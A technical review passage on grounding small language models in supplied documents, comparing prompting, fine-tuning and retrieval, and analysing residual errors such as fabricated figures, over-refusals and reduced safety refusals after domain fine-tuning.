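Instructions have worked best when a model could follow them without weighing evidence, such as instructions to cite a document after each sentence, leave an employer's name unchanged, or write "REFUSE" in a field when the tool it needs is missing. They have worked worst when the model had to judge whether several partly relevant documents together answer the question, or whether a plausible phrase claims more than its source supports. Training made its largest measured difference on the first judgement, and there is no comparable test for the second.

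For the leave policy, a company could reasonably rely on an instruction to quote the sentence behind each answer. It should be more doubtful that an instruction will stop a small model from answering a question about part-time staff with the figure for full-time staff. The company can check by running the intended model on real questions, both answerable and unanswerable, and counting fabrications and over-refusals separately. Even zero failures in 100 questions would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3.7%, by the formula that Ali and colleagues used.

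*Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) notes that hand-written prompts are highly sensitive to wording, so it is worth trying several versions. The paper proposes a middle course between written instructions and fine-tuning, called a soft prompt. This is a short series of trained numerical vectors that replaces the written instructions while the model's weights stay fixed. It requires far fewer trainable values than even the less demanding forms of fine-tuning. *POaaS* (2026) describes another option for small models on personal devices, a controller that corrects or clarifies the user's request before the model receives it. This also leaves the model unchanged, and a developer can combine it with retrieval.

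### What each costs

Fine-tuning costs far more up front than writing a prompt, and the labels can be the largest expense. Mishra and colleagues needed a verdict on every document, so they used a panel of language models, and two people then reviewed the conflict label of each training example. Answer-only training needs much less labeling because each example requires only a question, its documents and a correct answer or refusal.

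The advantage of fine-tuning over a long prompt grows with use, because the model has to process the prompt again for every question unless the system can store the result. The 1,965-word prompt is longer than the five documents it accompanies, which total about 1,100 words on average. After training, 40 words could replace those instructions with almost no loss in performance. The shorter prompt leaves more room for evidence on a personal device with little memory.

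Generating the trace offsets some of that saving. With the 40-word prompt, trace-trained models wrote 4.6 to 8.6 times as much as untuned ones, and because models generate one token at a time, the user waits correspondingly longer. Llama and Qwen 7B wrote slightly less after answer-only training than before it, and still refused most of the unanswerable questions. Answer-only training is therefore probably the better choice where speed matters more than a few extra over-refusals. This may not apply to every model, since Mistral's outputs after answer-only training averaged 1,545 characters, five times their original length.

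## Fine-tuning compared and combined with retrieval

A model that follows its documents perfectly still cannot answer an employee if the right document never reaches it. Retrieval supplies evidence, and fine-tuning on evidence-grounded pairs teaches a model to use it. A company can do either, both or neither. For the question about carrying over leave days, these are the likely results:

| | Leave policy not in the input | Leave policy in the input |
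|---|---|---|
| Model not fine-tuned | Invents a figure | Could answer correctly, but may overlook the rule or add to it |
| Model fine-tuned on evidence-grounded pairs | Declines, if its training included refusals | Answers from the policy |

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested models with and without fine-tuning, and with and without supplied evidence. Supplying evidence raised the smallest model's score much more than fine-tuning did. However, that evidence was written to support the right answer, and ordinary search results are harder to use.

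### When the passage contains the answer

Pandey argues that small models mostly fail to use retrieved passages, even good ones. Pandey tested five models with 360 million to eight billion parameters, none fine-tuned for the task. Half of the 1,000 test questions were single-fact questions from Natural Questions, and the other half came from HotpotQA. The document collection held 500,000 short passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia. For 756 questions, at least one passage contained the reference answer, and in the "oracle" condition Pandey put one such passage first in the input. In another condition, the models received the passages that an ordinary search by meaning returned.

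Pandey also asked each model every question without passages. A question counted as known to a model if the model's answer exactly matched the reference, and as unknown otherwise. The table shows how many answers were correct with passages.

| Model | Questions known | Unknown, ordinary search | Unknown, guaranteed passage | Known, ordinary search | Known, guaranteed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
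| SmolLM2 360M | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.5% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

With a guaranteed passage, the 7B model gave the right answer to only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer alone. On the questions it could answer alone, it lost 41.6 points. The net effect on accuracy is

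net change = (share unknown × points gained) − (share known × points lost)

For the 7B model this gives:

ordinary search: 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 points

guaranteed passage: 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 11.9 − 7.7 ≈ +4.2 points

Retrieval therefore lowered overall accuracy from 18.5% to about 15.5% with ordinary search, but raised it to about 22.7% when the passage was guaranteed to contain the answer. The same calculation gives gains of four to five percentage points for the 1.5B and 3B models when the passage was guaranteed to contain the answer.

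Pandey classified 2,588 wrong answers that models gave when supplied with passages guaranteed to contain the correct answer. At every model size, most of the wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model described it as a body of water. Another 24% of the 7B model's failures were refusals, or nearly one in five of all questions. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. In a 200-question pilot, the 3B model scored 19.5% without passages and at most 12.5% with them, even when the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge.

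### Weaknesses in the test

Splitting questions into known and unknown exaggerates both effects, because accuracy on known questions starts at 100% and can only fall, while accuracy on unknown ones starts at zero and can only rise. A model that got some answers right by luck would lose part of them after any change to the prompt, even one that added no passage. The net change is more trustworthy than either of its parts because it is the difference in total accuracy, which doesn't have this problem.

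Exact-match scoring also puts retrieval at a disadvantage if passages lead the model to answer in full sentences. Accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the 7B model's score with passages from 14.6% to about 21%. Answers given without passages would need the same correction, so the effect on the net change is unclear.

A larger problem is that Pandey chose the guaranteed passages by searching for the words of the answer, so a passage that mentions Denmark in passing would qualify for the Jutland question. The collection held about 2% of Wikipedia, so it should have included the article behind a given question about one time in 50, yet three quarters of the questions had a match. Other articles can state the same fact, but many of the matches were probably incidental. Pandey acknowledges that some may have been, and reports that leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed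 accuracy by no more than a point. That check would reveal little if far more than 15% of the passages were unsuitable.

Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable responses. In one case, the 3B model declined to name the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber. The refusal was appropriate if the passage did not connect him with the musical.

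The small collection also made ordinary search unusually poor. The top five results contained the answer for 28% of the Natural Questions items and 21% of the HotpotQA items. A company searching its own policies should do better. It should also lose less, because a small model knows almost none of the company's internal rules, so the second term of the formula is close to zero. The three-point loss therefore poorly predicts the result for a company's own documents.

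Compression probably matters less. The SmolLM2 and Qwen models stored each weight in four bits, but Llama 3.1 8B, which ran at 16 bits, also did worse with ordinary search. On 200 questions, it scored 24.0% without passages and at most 17.5% with ordinary search.

### Other tests of untuned models

Several studies found that small models use passages much better than this. *NanoKnow* reported large gains at every size, and the smallest untuned model that Uzunoglu and colleagues tested gained 37 points. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 small models on 500 questions in Russian. Each model received the reference documents, and three judge models rated its answers from 0 to 1.

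| Model, with documents | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 4B (updated version) | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Pandey used the same Qwen 2.5 models, also in compressed form. Only GPT-5 mini was also tested without documents, and its correctness fell to 0.47. A 7B model is unlikely to know more than GPT-5 mini, so the 7B model's score of 0.64 suggests that the documents helped it considerably. The judges may have been lenient, however, because Baturova and colleagues chose them by how well they rejected answers to unrelated questions, which are far easier to spot than a small addition to a correct answer. The updated Qwen3 4B nearly matched GPT-5 mini on correctness but not on faithfulness.

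Exact-match scores are not always low either. *Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 51.4% on Natural Questions with passages. Pandey's figures for the same model with guaranteed passages imply an overall score of about 13%. But in Subramanian and colleagues' tests, the older Pythia 1B, which has no instruction training, scored 66.9%, which suggests that their scoring gave credit for copying text that happened to contain the answer.

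*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) provides some support for Pandey. It describes an offline Android app that answers clinical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, using a compressed Gemma 4 E4B model and 87 guideline documents. On 312 clinical cases from Kenya, the model's answers contained 32.8% of the experts' key facts without retrieval and 27.9% with it. In an earlier version of the app, a better search model raised the share of relevant passages from 27.0% to 39.6%, but the share of key facts in the answers barely changed (12.5% to 12.6%). Compression had little effect here too. Without retrieval, versions with four, eight and 16 bits per weight scored within about a point of one another.

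Retrieval lowered the scores of larger models more, so these results do not point to a weakness peculiar to small models. Models also earn credit for facts recalled from memory, and a model that keeps to three passages will state fewer of those, so some of the loss may come from greater faithfulness to the passages. Ren concludes that the best remaining option on a phone is to fine-tune the small model to give specific advice while staying within its sources.

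*Noēsis* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile some of these findings. Its system works out the answer to a factual question in advance, so the model only has to report a stated value. With this system, a two-billion-parameter model reaches what the paper calls factual parity. How well a small model uses its evidence seems to depend heavily on how much work it has left to do. It has little to do when a policy gives the carry-over limit in one sentence, but must combine facts from different articles to answer a HotpotQA question.

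### Retrieval and fine-tuning on a reactor examination

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* compares fine-tuning, retrieval and their combination on the same 697 multiple-choice questions. The questions come from 14 engineering exams that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set between 2015 and 2021, and the pass mark is 80%. The model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, is not small by most definitions, but it runs on one workstation.

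The researchers trained the model with LoRA on 3,577 other questions from the Commission's question banks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the targets, which explain step by step why the correct option is right. In plain fine-tuning, the input contained only the question. Their version of RAFT also included up to four passages found by keyword search in seven engineering handbooks. They divided the handbooks either into overlapping passages of 1,000 characters or by section. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the number of papers passed in brackets.

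| Training | No retrieval | Fixed-length passages | Passages by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% (0) | 62.3% (0) | 64.6% (0) |
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.6% (4) | 79.8% (8) | 77.6% (5) |
| RAFT | – | 77.5% (5) | 75.5% (4) |

Fine-tuning alone helped much more than retrieval alone, and combining plain fine-tuning with retrieval of fixed-length passages gave the best result. Fine-tuning alone added 23.7 points and retrieving fixed-length passages alone added 10.3. Together they added 27.8, less than the 34.0 expected if the gains were additive, apparently because training on the question banks had taught the model part of what the handbooks would have supplied.

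The advantage of fine-tuning depends on having such a question bank. The Commission took 40 of each paper's 50 questions directly from the banks. The researchers removed exact copies of test questions from the training data, and the best score stayed at 79.8% when they also excluded 93 test questions that resembled training questions. But the remaining training questions still covered the same syllabus as the test, in the same style. A company rarely has thousands of questions like the ones its employees will ask, and its rules change more often than exam subjects such as thermodynamics. The plain fine-tuning was also closed-book, so using it on unfamiliar internal facts could teach a model to guess.

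RAFT trailed plain fine-tuning by 2.3 points (16 questions) with fixed-length passages and 2.2 points (15 questions) with passages by section, even though its training inputs matched the inputs used in the test. The researchers' preferred explanation is that the training pairs were mismatched. Gemini wrote each target explanation from passages found by one search method, but the training input contained passages found by another. Some targets may therefore have stated facts absent from the input, which would teach the model to make confident claims without support. The researchers have not yet measured how much the two sets of passages overlap.

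They also suggest that keyword search in a few relevant handbooks returned little distracting material, so training to cope with distractors had little value. Another possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens on each training example. The retrieved passages could fill 7,000 characters, or very roughly 1,700 tokens, leaving little room for the question and explanation. If the training program cut off the longer examples, the model would have missed the ends of some explanations.

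The difference may also be partly chance, since the researchers trained each version only once and say that variation between runs could account for two or three points. However, RAFT scored lower for both types of reactor and both kinds of passage. The examination did not measure fabrication, and a model can choose the correct letter by using the passage, its memory or faulty reasoning.

Other evidence favours including documents in training. In the experiment by Lee, Lin and Tan, training on pairs of correct and misleading passages sharply reduced errors. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made small models better at answering from several documents and less sensitive to partly irrelevant ones. The reactor result is therefore weak evidence against training with documents, but it gives developers a reason to write each target from exactly the passages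 in its input. It also suggests retesting the search settings after training, because the untrained model did better with passages divided by section and the trained ones with fixed-length passages.

### Small models trained to quote their sources

Training can also start much earlier in a model's development. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes Pleias-RAG, a pair of models with 350 million and about one billion parameters. The French company Pleias designed them solely to answer from supplied sources and trained them on 3.1 million examples, or about 9.5 billion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

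To make each training example, one language model wrote a question from an excerpt of an openly licensed document, and a keyword search added other excerpts. Another model then wrote a structured analysis of the question and sources, followed by an answer with a short quotation for each statement. In early tests, a model trained with a fixed number of sources did badly when given fewer and sometimes invented the missing ones. Langlais and colleagues therefore varied the number of sources from one to ten, and shuffled their order in half of the examples so that the model would not always favour the first.

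Both models outperformed other models below four billion parameters on HotpotQA and a similar test, and were competitive with models of seven or eight billion. Of the 864 questions that Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both got wrong, the 350-million-parameter model answered 407 at least partly correctly. In Pandey's test, a general model of about that size got nothing right when given passages, so specialised training may matter more than size for answering questions from passages.

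The benchmarks score only the final answer, so these results show that the models find answers well, but not how often they fabricate. The judge, Gemma 3 12B, was also closely related to the models that wrote the training data. Langlais and colleagues compared Pleias-RAG with other companies' models but not with Pleias-RAG's own models before this training, so the size of the training's effect is unknown.

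One reported fault remains. When asked who the chess player Magnus Carlsen's wife is, the model gives his general biography instead if the sources discuss him but never mention her. The refusal examples may explain this. They made up about 5% of the data, and each paired a question with completely unrelated sources. The T5 model trained on random passages likewise rarely refused when the passages were related to the question.

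Untuned models often fail to quote sources exactly. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked Qwen3 8B to follow every claim with a document number and a word-for-word quotation. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from many professions, it scored 56.4 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 5.6 for quoting the right passages. Inaccurate copying was part of the problem. On another test, its quotation score rose from 12.8 to 61.9 when a program replaced nearly correct quotations with the closest text in the cited document. This correction requires no training, but it did not always help. Gemma 3 12B's quotation score on biomedical questions fell from 28.8 to 20.9.

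A more recent model, B1ade-1B, learned to cite without any direct reward for doing so. Subramanian and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers for resembling a reference answer. The trained model cited a passage in 42.4% of its answers, compared with 36.9% of the training examples. The test questions differed from the training questions, so this comparison does not prove that the reward caused the increase.

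In a test with retrieved passages, B1ade-1B was more faithful than the untuned model (0.681 against 0.639 on a scale of 0 to 1) but less correct (0.541 against 0.636). Its average over four measures was also lower, at 0.654 against 0.684. Training a small model to stay closer to its sources can make its answers worse overall, which is a reason for a company to measure correctness and faithfulness separately.

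### Errors in a deployed service

Field data from a Korean financial chatbot show that many errors can remain even when a system has retrieval. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that human assessors reviewed 2,265 of the chatbot's answers and flagged 960 for problems including outdated documents and poor responses to attempts at manipulation. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. If the same share of all 960 flagged answers were hallucinations, they would make up about 21.9% of the 2,265 answers. This estimate also assumes that assessors missed no hallucinations among the answers they did not flag.

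| Type of error | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or opinion that the documents do not support | 82 | 36.6% |
| Answer given although the documents lack it | 65 | 29.0% |
| Contradiction of the documents or the conversation | 45 | 20.1% |
| Reply that does not address the question | 21 | 9.4% |
| Refusal although the documents contain the answer | 11 | 4.9% |

Cho and colleagues count over-refusals and irrelevant replies as hallucinations. Excluding these leaves 192 cases and lowers the estimate to about 19% of all answers. They do not name the service's model or say how it would have performed without retrieval, so we cannot tell from this figure how many errors retrieval had already prevented. Still, the answers were unreliable even with a working search system and a real document collection.

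The types of error also suggest where each remedy could help. In the 65 cases where the documents lacked the answer, a better search might have found the right document, and a model trained to refuse might have declined to answer. In the 127 cases of unsupported claims or contradictions, the documents contained enough evidence to answer, so better search would have done little to help.

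## Errors that remain after fine-tuning and side effects of the training

Models fine-tuned on evidence-grounded pairs still produce unsupported claims and contradictions. These errors have different causes, and fixing some of them requires better documents or a calculator rather than more training.

### Remaining errors by cause

The financial answers in the table below come from a model that Li and Liu trained to summarise company reports (*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, 2026). The others are answers that test questions in *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) could lead a model to give.

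| Cause | What the evidence states | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and calculations | Data-centre revenue rose by 142% | Growth was 13% |
| Plausible additions | Nothing about cash flow | Operating cash flow was $1,038 million |
| Dropped qualifiers | More people in Dallas shared cars than used public transport in 2015 | More people shared cars in 2009 |
| Wrong combination of passages | One passage calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker, and another calls it William Shakespeare | The tiger is called Richard Parker, with no mention of the conflict |
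| False evidence | Wood is magnetic | A branch floats because wood is magnetic |

Fine-tuned models still get numbers wrong because the SFT loss treats a digit like any other token, although one wrong digit makes the whole sentence false. In *FinLoRA*, an undated demonstration, Patel reports that a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 34,799 examples from company filings, matched the reference number exactly in 52.2% of cases, up from 35.8% before training. Some mismatches may only be differences in format. Calculations are harder still. After Li and Liu trained Mistral 7B on financial calculations alone, it came within 1% of the right result on 16 of 50 test problems, compared with none before training, but only three results were exact. A developer who needs calculated figures should let a program do the arithmetic.

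A model can also attach the right number to the wrong subject. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026), a tuned Mistral 7B checked a claim that male prisoners are ten times as likely to harm themselves as female prisoners. In the evidence, female prisoners were the more likely group, but the model matched the words "ten times" and missed the reversal.

Plausible additions and dropped qualifiers often survive because checkers overlook them in the training targets, as the original RAGTruth annotators did in model answers.

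Wrong combinations are hard to catch because each part of the answer appears in the evidence. Given both the leave policy and the flexitime policy, a model could combine the five-day limit from one with the three-month deadline from the other. A checker that looks for each phrase separately would pass that answer. Evidence about a slightly different case causes similar problems. Kumar found that both the tuned Mistral and GPT-4o misjudged claims when the evidence described a related but distinct experimental condition.

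### A model that learned to invent financial figures

Li and Liu show that fine-tuning can make fabrication far worse even when every test input contains a document. They used QLoRA to train Mistral 7B for one pass through each of several datasets, then asked it to summarise 240 financial texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 excerpted from real annual reports.

They sorted invented quantities into three levels by how hard they are to detect:

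- **Overt:** an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a simple pattern search can find.
- **Covert-explicit:** an amount without a currency, such as "1011 million", which a program has to compare with the source.
- **Covert-implicit:** a claim that implies a quantity without giving an amount, such as "maintained stable debt levels". Unsupported percentages also belong here.

The table shows the share of summaries with at least one detected error at each level. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

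| Training data | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% (3.8–10.1%) | 3.8% | 17.9% |
| 1,000 financial language tasks | 82.5% (77.6–87.2%) | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| 3,500 financial language tasks | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 language tasks, 500 questions about concepts and 2,000 calculations | 90.8% (86.5–93.9%) | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The language tasks were summaries, lists of key points and lists of risk factors. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 98% for the last model, and the count for the untuned model, 15 of 240, is 6.3%. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main result.

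The detector reliably catches only overt errors. In a sample of outputs checked by two annotators, it missed about 1% of the overt errors they agreed on but nearly half of those at each of the other levels. It also raised false alarms. Li and Liu attribute most of the 17.9% measured for the untuned model to faithful paraphrases, and nearly all of the model's reported overt errors to dollar amounts it had copied correctly.

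Half of the inputs contained no absolute amounts, so any currency amount in their summaries was invented. The untuned model invented an amount in 1 of these 120 summaries. It did so in 116 after training on 1,000 language tasks, and in 108 after training on the full mixture. The training run on 1,000 tasks updated the weights only about 63 times, with 16 examples per update.

The tuned models repeated the same few figures regardless of the input. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries from the model trained on 1,000 language tasks, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the model trained on the mixture. In the example from the table of causes, the source was a report on growth in data-centre revenue that contained no dollar amounts. The untuned model repeated the figure of 142%. The tuned model reported revenue of $1.3 billion, growth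 of 13%, a cash flow and a decline in operating income, none of which was in the source.

Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations makes invention worse, but their detailed results only partly support this. Adding concepts and calculations raised the overt rate from 58.8% to 95.0% on synthetic texts that contained amounts, but lowered it from 90.0% to 77.5% on the real reports. The model trained on 3,500 language tasks is also a poor control. On all 27 of the synthetic inputs that Li and Liu inspected, it repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it little opportunity to invent anything else.

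### Whether those training targets were supported

This result would count against evidence-grounded training only if the inputs had supported the training targets. Every example had an instruction, an input and an output, so the format was open-book. The language tasks were synthetic and derived from public financial texts, but Li and Liu do not say whether the figures in the outputs also appeared in the inputs or whether anyone checked.

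The results are compatible with two explanations. If the targets contained unsupported figures, the model learned the most common ones, as Kang and colleagues' "blind guess" predicts. The recurring amounts fit this explanation well. If the targets were supported but every input contained amounts, the model may have learned that a summary always includes revenue, growth and cash flow, because no training example would have shown it when to leave them out.

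When the model trained on 3,500 language tasks repeated itself, it mostly repeated figures from the input. This favours the second explanation, because training on figures unrelated to the inputs is unlikely to have taught the model to copy. The model trained on 1,000 tasks also invented less on synthetic texts that contained amounts (58.8%) than on those that did not (100%).

The study is therefore evidence against training on documents with neither checked targets nor examples of omission. It doesn't test the full recipe, which includes both. The second explanation describes the same fault as training a question-answering model without refusals, except that a summarization model should leave out the missing figure and continue the summary. Li and Liu suggest adding examples of such omissions but did not test them. A developer could create them by copying each training text that contains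 amounts and removing the amounts from both the copy and its target summary.

Training only the attention layers kept Kaplan and colleagues' model from learning new facts. Li and Liu also trained only those layers, but their model still learned a set of stock figures and when to insert them.

After training on 1,000 language tasks, the score for lists of key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, and the score for lists of risk factors rose from 3.6 to 4.4, but the score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. Each task had only ten test items. A developer who tested only extraction would have missed the drop in summary quality and concluded that the training worked.

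### Missing, conflicting and false evidence

The financial summaries had one source each. Ming and colleagues tested what models do when the supplied passages are defective. They built 4,900 questions, mostly by having a language model rewrite passages from existing datasets, and then checked the results with other models, people or text matching. There are three tasks:

- **Unanswerable (2,400 questions):** the passage is on topic, but the rewriting removed the answer. The model should reply "unknown".
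- **Inconsistent (1,500 questions):** two passages support different answers. The model should reply "conflict".
- **Counterfactual (1,000 questions):** a passage argues for a false answer to a school science question. The model should choose the answer that the passage supports.

The 18 models date from 2024 or earlier and had no extra training for these tasks. They scored between 13.6 and 68.4 points lower on unanswerable questions than on the original passages. Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly but recognised only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. Accuracy on answerable questions is therefore a weak predictor of whether a model notices that an answer is missing. Roig later found the same with many more models.

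Results on conflicting passages varied widely by model family. The Phi-3 models averaged 5.8% and the GPT-4 models about 89%. Most models did about as well with the rewritten passage alone as with the original alone, so the difficulty was noticing that the two passages disagreed. Asking models to explain their answers improved results on both conflicting passages and unanswerable questions, but the best score on unanswerable questions was still only 71.8%.

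Prompting a model to look for conflicts has a side effect similar to over-refusal. With that instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy on normal passages fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's fell from 85% to 83%.

On the counterfactual task, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. When given a passage that supported a false answer, it chose that answer 47.5% of the time, whereas people found the supported answer 95% of the time. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that the scoring accepts an answer that agrees with the passage even when it is factually wrong, so a model loses a point for answering that wood is buoyant if the passage contradicts this. The 47.5% therefore measures faithfulness to the passage, and most users would want it to be low for this kind of question.

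In a newer test, models were much more likely to follow false evidence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, started with 203 questions comparing medical treatments, each with reports of the clinical trials that answer it. They replaced the treatment in the question and the reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. This produced 809 altered cases, some with trial evidence for the benefits of heroin or a bowling ball.

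Nine models answered, five of them with seven or eight billion parameters. Without the reports, they were more likely to call the effect of the altered treatment uncertain. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatment, regardless of what had replaced it. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. For every model, the average share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and a seven-billion-parameter model tuned on medical text were about as insensitive to the alterations as the other small models.

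The models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had noticed a problem. One response questioned the reliability of a trial in which cocaine was part of an HIV treatment. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean some flat, absorbable material. A third planned the calculation for the "ladder arm" of the trial without questioning the term.

These medical tasks differ from those in *FaithEval*, which may explain why GPT-4o followed the passage less readily there. A school science question has a well-known true answer among the options, which a model may recall instead of using the passage. A model has no remembered answer about how well a ladder treats HIV, so the trial reports are its only source. The medical questions are also about what the given studies show, so a faithful answer follows the studies, although a clinician would query the reports before summarising them. Mo and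 colleagues accept that following the context is usually desirable and don't propose a general rule for when a model should stop doing so.

### Why a perfectly faithful model repeats a false document

When a leave policy goes out of date, the model receives the same input as it did while the policy was correct, so without another source of information it must give the same answer.

Simple arithmetic shows when faithfulness is worth having anyway. Let f be the share of questions on which the model follows its evidence, r the share on which the evidence is right, and m the share on which the model's memory is right. If these are independent and the evidence always gives an answer, then

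share of true answers = f·r + (1 − f)·m

Raising f, the model's faithfulness to the supplied text, increases the share of true answers whenever the text is more likely to be right (r) than the model's memory (m). For internal rules, r might be 0.95 and m only 0.10, so raising f from 0.8 to 1 increases the share from 78% to 95%. For well-known facts and unreliable web pages, raising f can reduce the share. With r = 0.70 and m = 0.90, the same increase in f lowers it from 74% to 70%. The "context addiction" that Uzunoglu and colleagues measured is an example of this harm, since their misleading sentences made r zero.

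Training a model to rely more on its own knowledge can instead make it neglect the supplied text. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for improving factuality can have this effect by making models too confident in what they remember.

A company can limit the damage from false documents by removing expired ones from the collection, and by keeping dates in the passages so that the model can prefer the newer of two. It can also use training targets that name the source. Unlike the bare answer "five days", the answer "The leave policy states that you can carry over five days" remains true when the policy is out of date, and it identifies the document to check.

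### Changes in truthfulness and safety

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the documents. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data and tested them outside those subjects. One test was TruthfulQA, which contains questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The score used here is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers among those listed. In the other test, Paramkusham counted how many responses to 200 harmful requests did not contain a refusal.

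The table shows averages over three QLoRA runs on unaltered training data.

| Measure | Model | Before training | Healthcare | Legal | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score | TinyLlama 1.1B | 37.4% | 36.7% | 37.0% | 35.5% |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 53.1% | 46.2% | 52.3% | 47.5% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Harmful requests not refused | TinyLlama 1.1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
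| | Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

The effects depended on the model as much as on the data. Gemma's TruthfulQA score fell five to seven points after training on healthcare or financial data, while Llama's rose about two points after training on legal or financial data. Both models refused harmful requests somewhat less often after training. TinyLlama had refused none even before training. Adding misleading sentences and other disturbances to the training data made no consistent difference.

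The datasets mix open-book and closed-book tasks, so this was not a test of evidence-grounded training. The healthcare data consist mostly of medical exam questions without documents, whereas the legal questions are about court cases and contract clauses included in the input. Gemma's losses were much smaller after legal training, but the documents may not be the reason, because Llama did equally well after financial training, much of which was closed-book. Paramkusham also cut training examples to 512 tokens, which may have removed the answers from long contracts. The legal models could therefore have changed less because they had less to learn from.

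Attempts to protect the models did not work well. When general safety conversations were mixed into the training data, the share of harmful requests that Gemma and Llama failed to refuse rose by 9.6 points on average and by about 45 points in the worst case, probably because most of the preferred responses in those conversations were helpful answers rather than refusals. A separate round of preference training changed almost nothing. Adding the weight changes from a safety-trained copy had little effect on refusals but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by a further four points.

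The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training, but the corrected figure is 10.2%. The scoring program had missed refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model had written them with a curly one. Anyone who counts refusals by searching for phrases, including refusals of unanswerable questions, should also read a sample of the outputs.

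### Instruction following

*Dancing in Chains* (2024) reported a larger decline on a different measure, instruction following. After training on question answering and summarisation from documents, Vicuna 7B's score fell by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49 on a scale of 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored the model's responses to open-ended requests without documents.

Faithfulness rose over the same training, from 0.43 to 0.82 on tasks that need full sentences and from 0.10 to 0.92 on tasks that need a short extract. The second gain exaggerates the improvement because an extract counted as faithful only if the whole output appeared word for word in the passage. A correct answer in the model's own sentence scored zero. The trade-off also worked in reverse. Taking a model trained on documents and then training it on general instruction data lowered its faithfulness on the full-sentence tasks from 0.82 to 0.55.

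Mixing general instructions with the document tasks avoided most of the loss in instruction following. The score returned to 0.75, while faithfulness barely changed, at 0.80 and 0.92. The researchers then had this model write several responses to each of a set of training inputs, scored the responses for faithfulness and quality, and trained the model again on the best ones. With only 2,000 such examples, it reached 0.77 for instruction following and 0.92 and 0.96 for faithfulness.

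Later work also supports mixing. For example, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that an even split worked best. The large drop occurred in a 2023 model trained on document tasks alone.

### Shortcuts that inflate the results

A test drawn from the same dataset as the training examples can hide all these problems, because a model can learn a quirk of the dataset instead of the intended skill. Kumar found a clear case in biomedical claim verification, where the model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or gives too little information. This is a classification task, but choosing the third label takes the same judgement as refusing to answer.

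Kumar used QLoRA to train three small models on 1,008 examples from SciFact, a set of claims written by experts. In the usual version of the task, the model receives only the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. Annotators marked none for claims with the third label, too little information, so the evidence field is empty in all 243 of those training examples and filled in all the others. A model can therefore identify that label perfectly by checking whether the field is empty, without reading the claim.

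On SciFact's own test set, all three models perfectly identified claims with too little information. Kumar then tested them on HealthVer, where such claims come with evidence that is relevant but inconclusive. He also trained the same models on 1,008 HealthVer examples and tested them on both datasets. The table gives F1 scores, and "overall" is the average over the three labels.

| Model | Training data | Overall, same dataset | Overall, other dataset | "Too little information", same dataset | "Too little information", other dataset |
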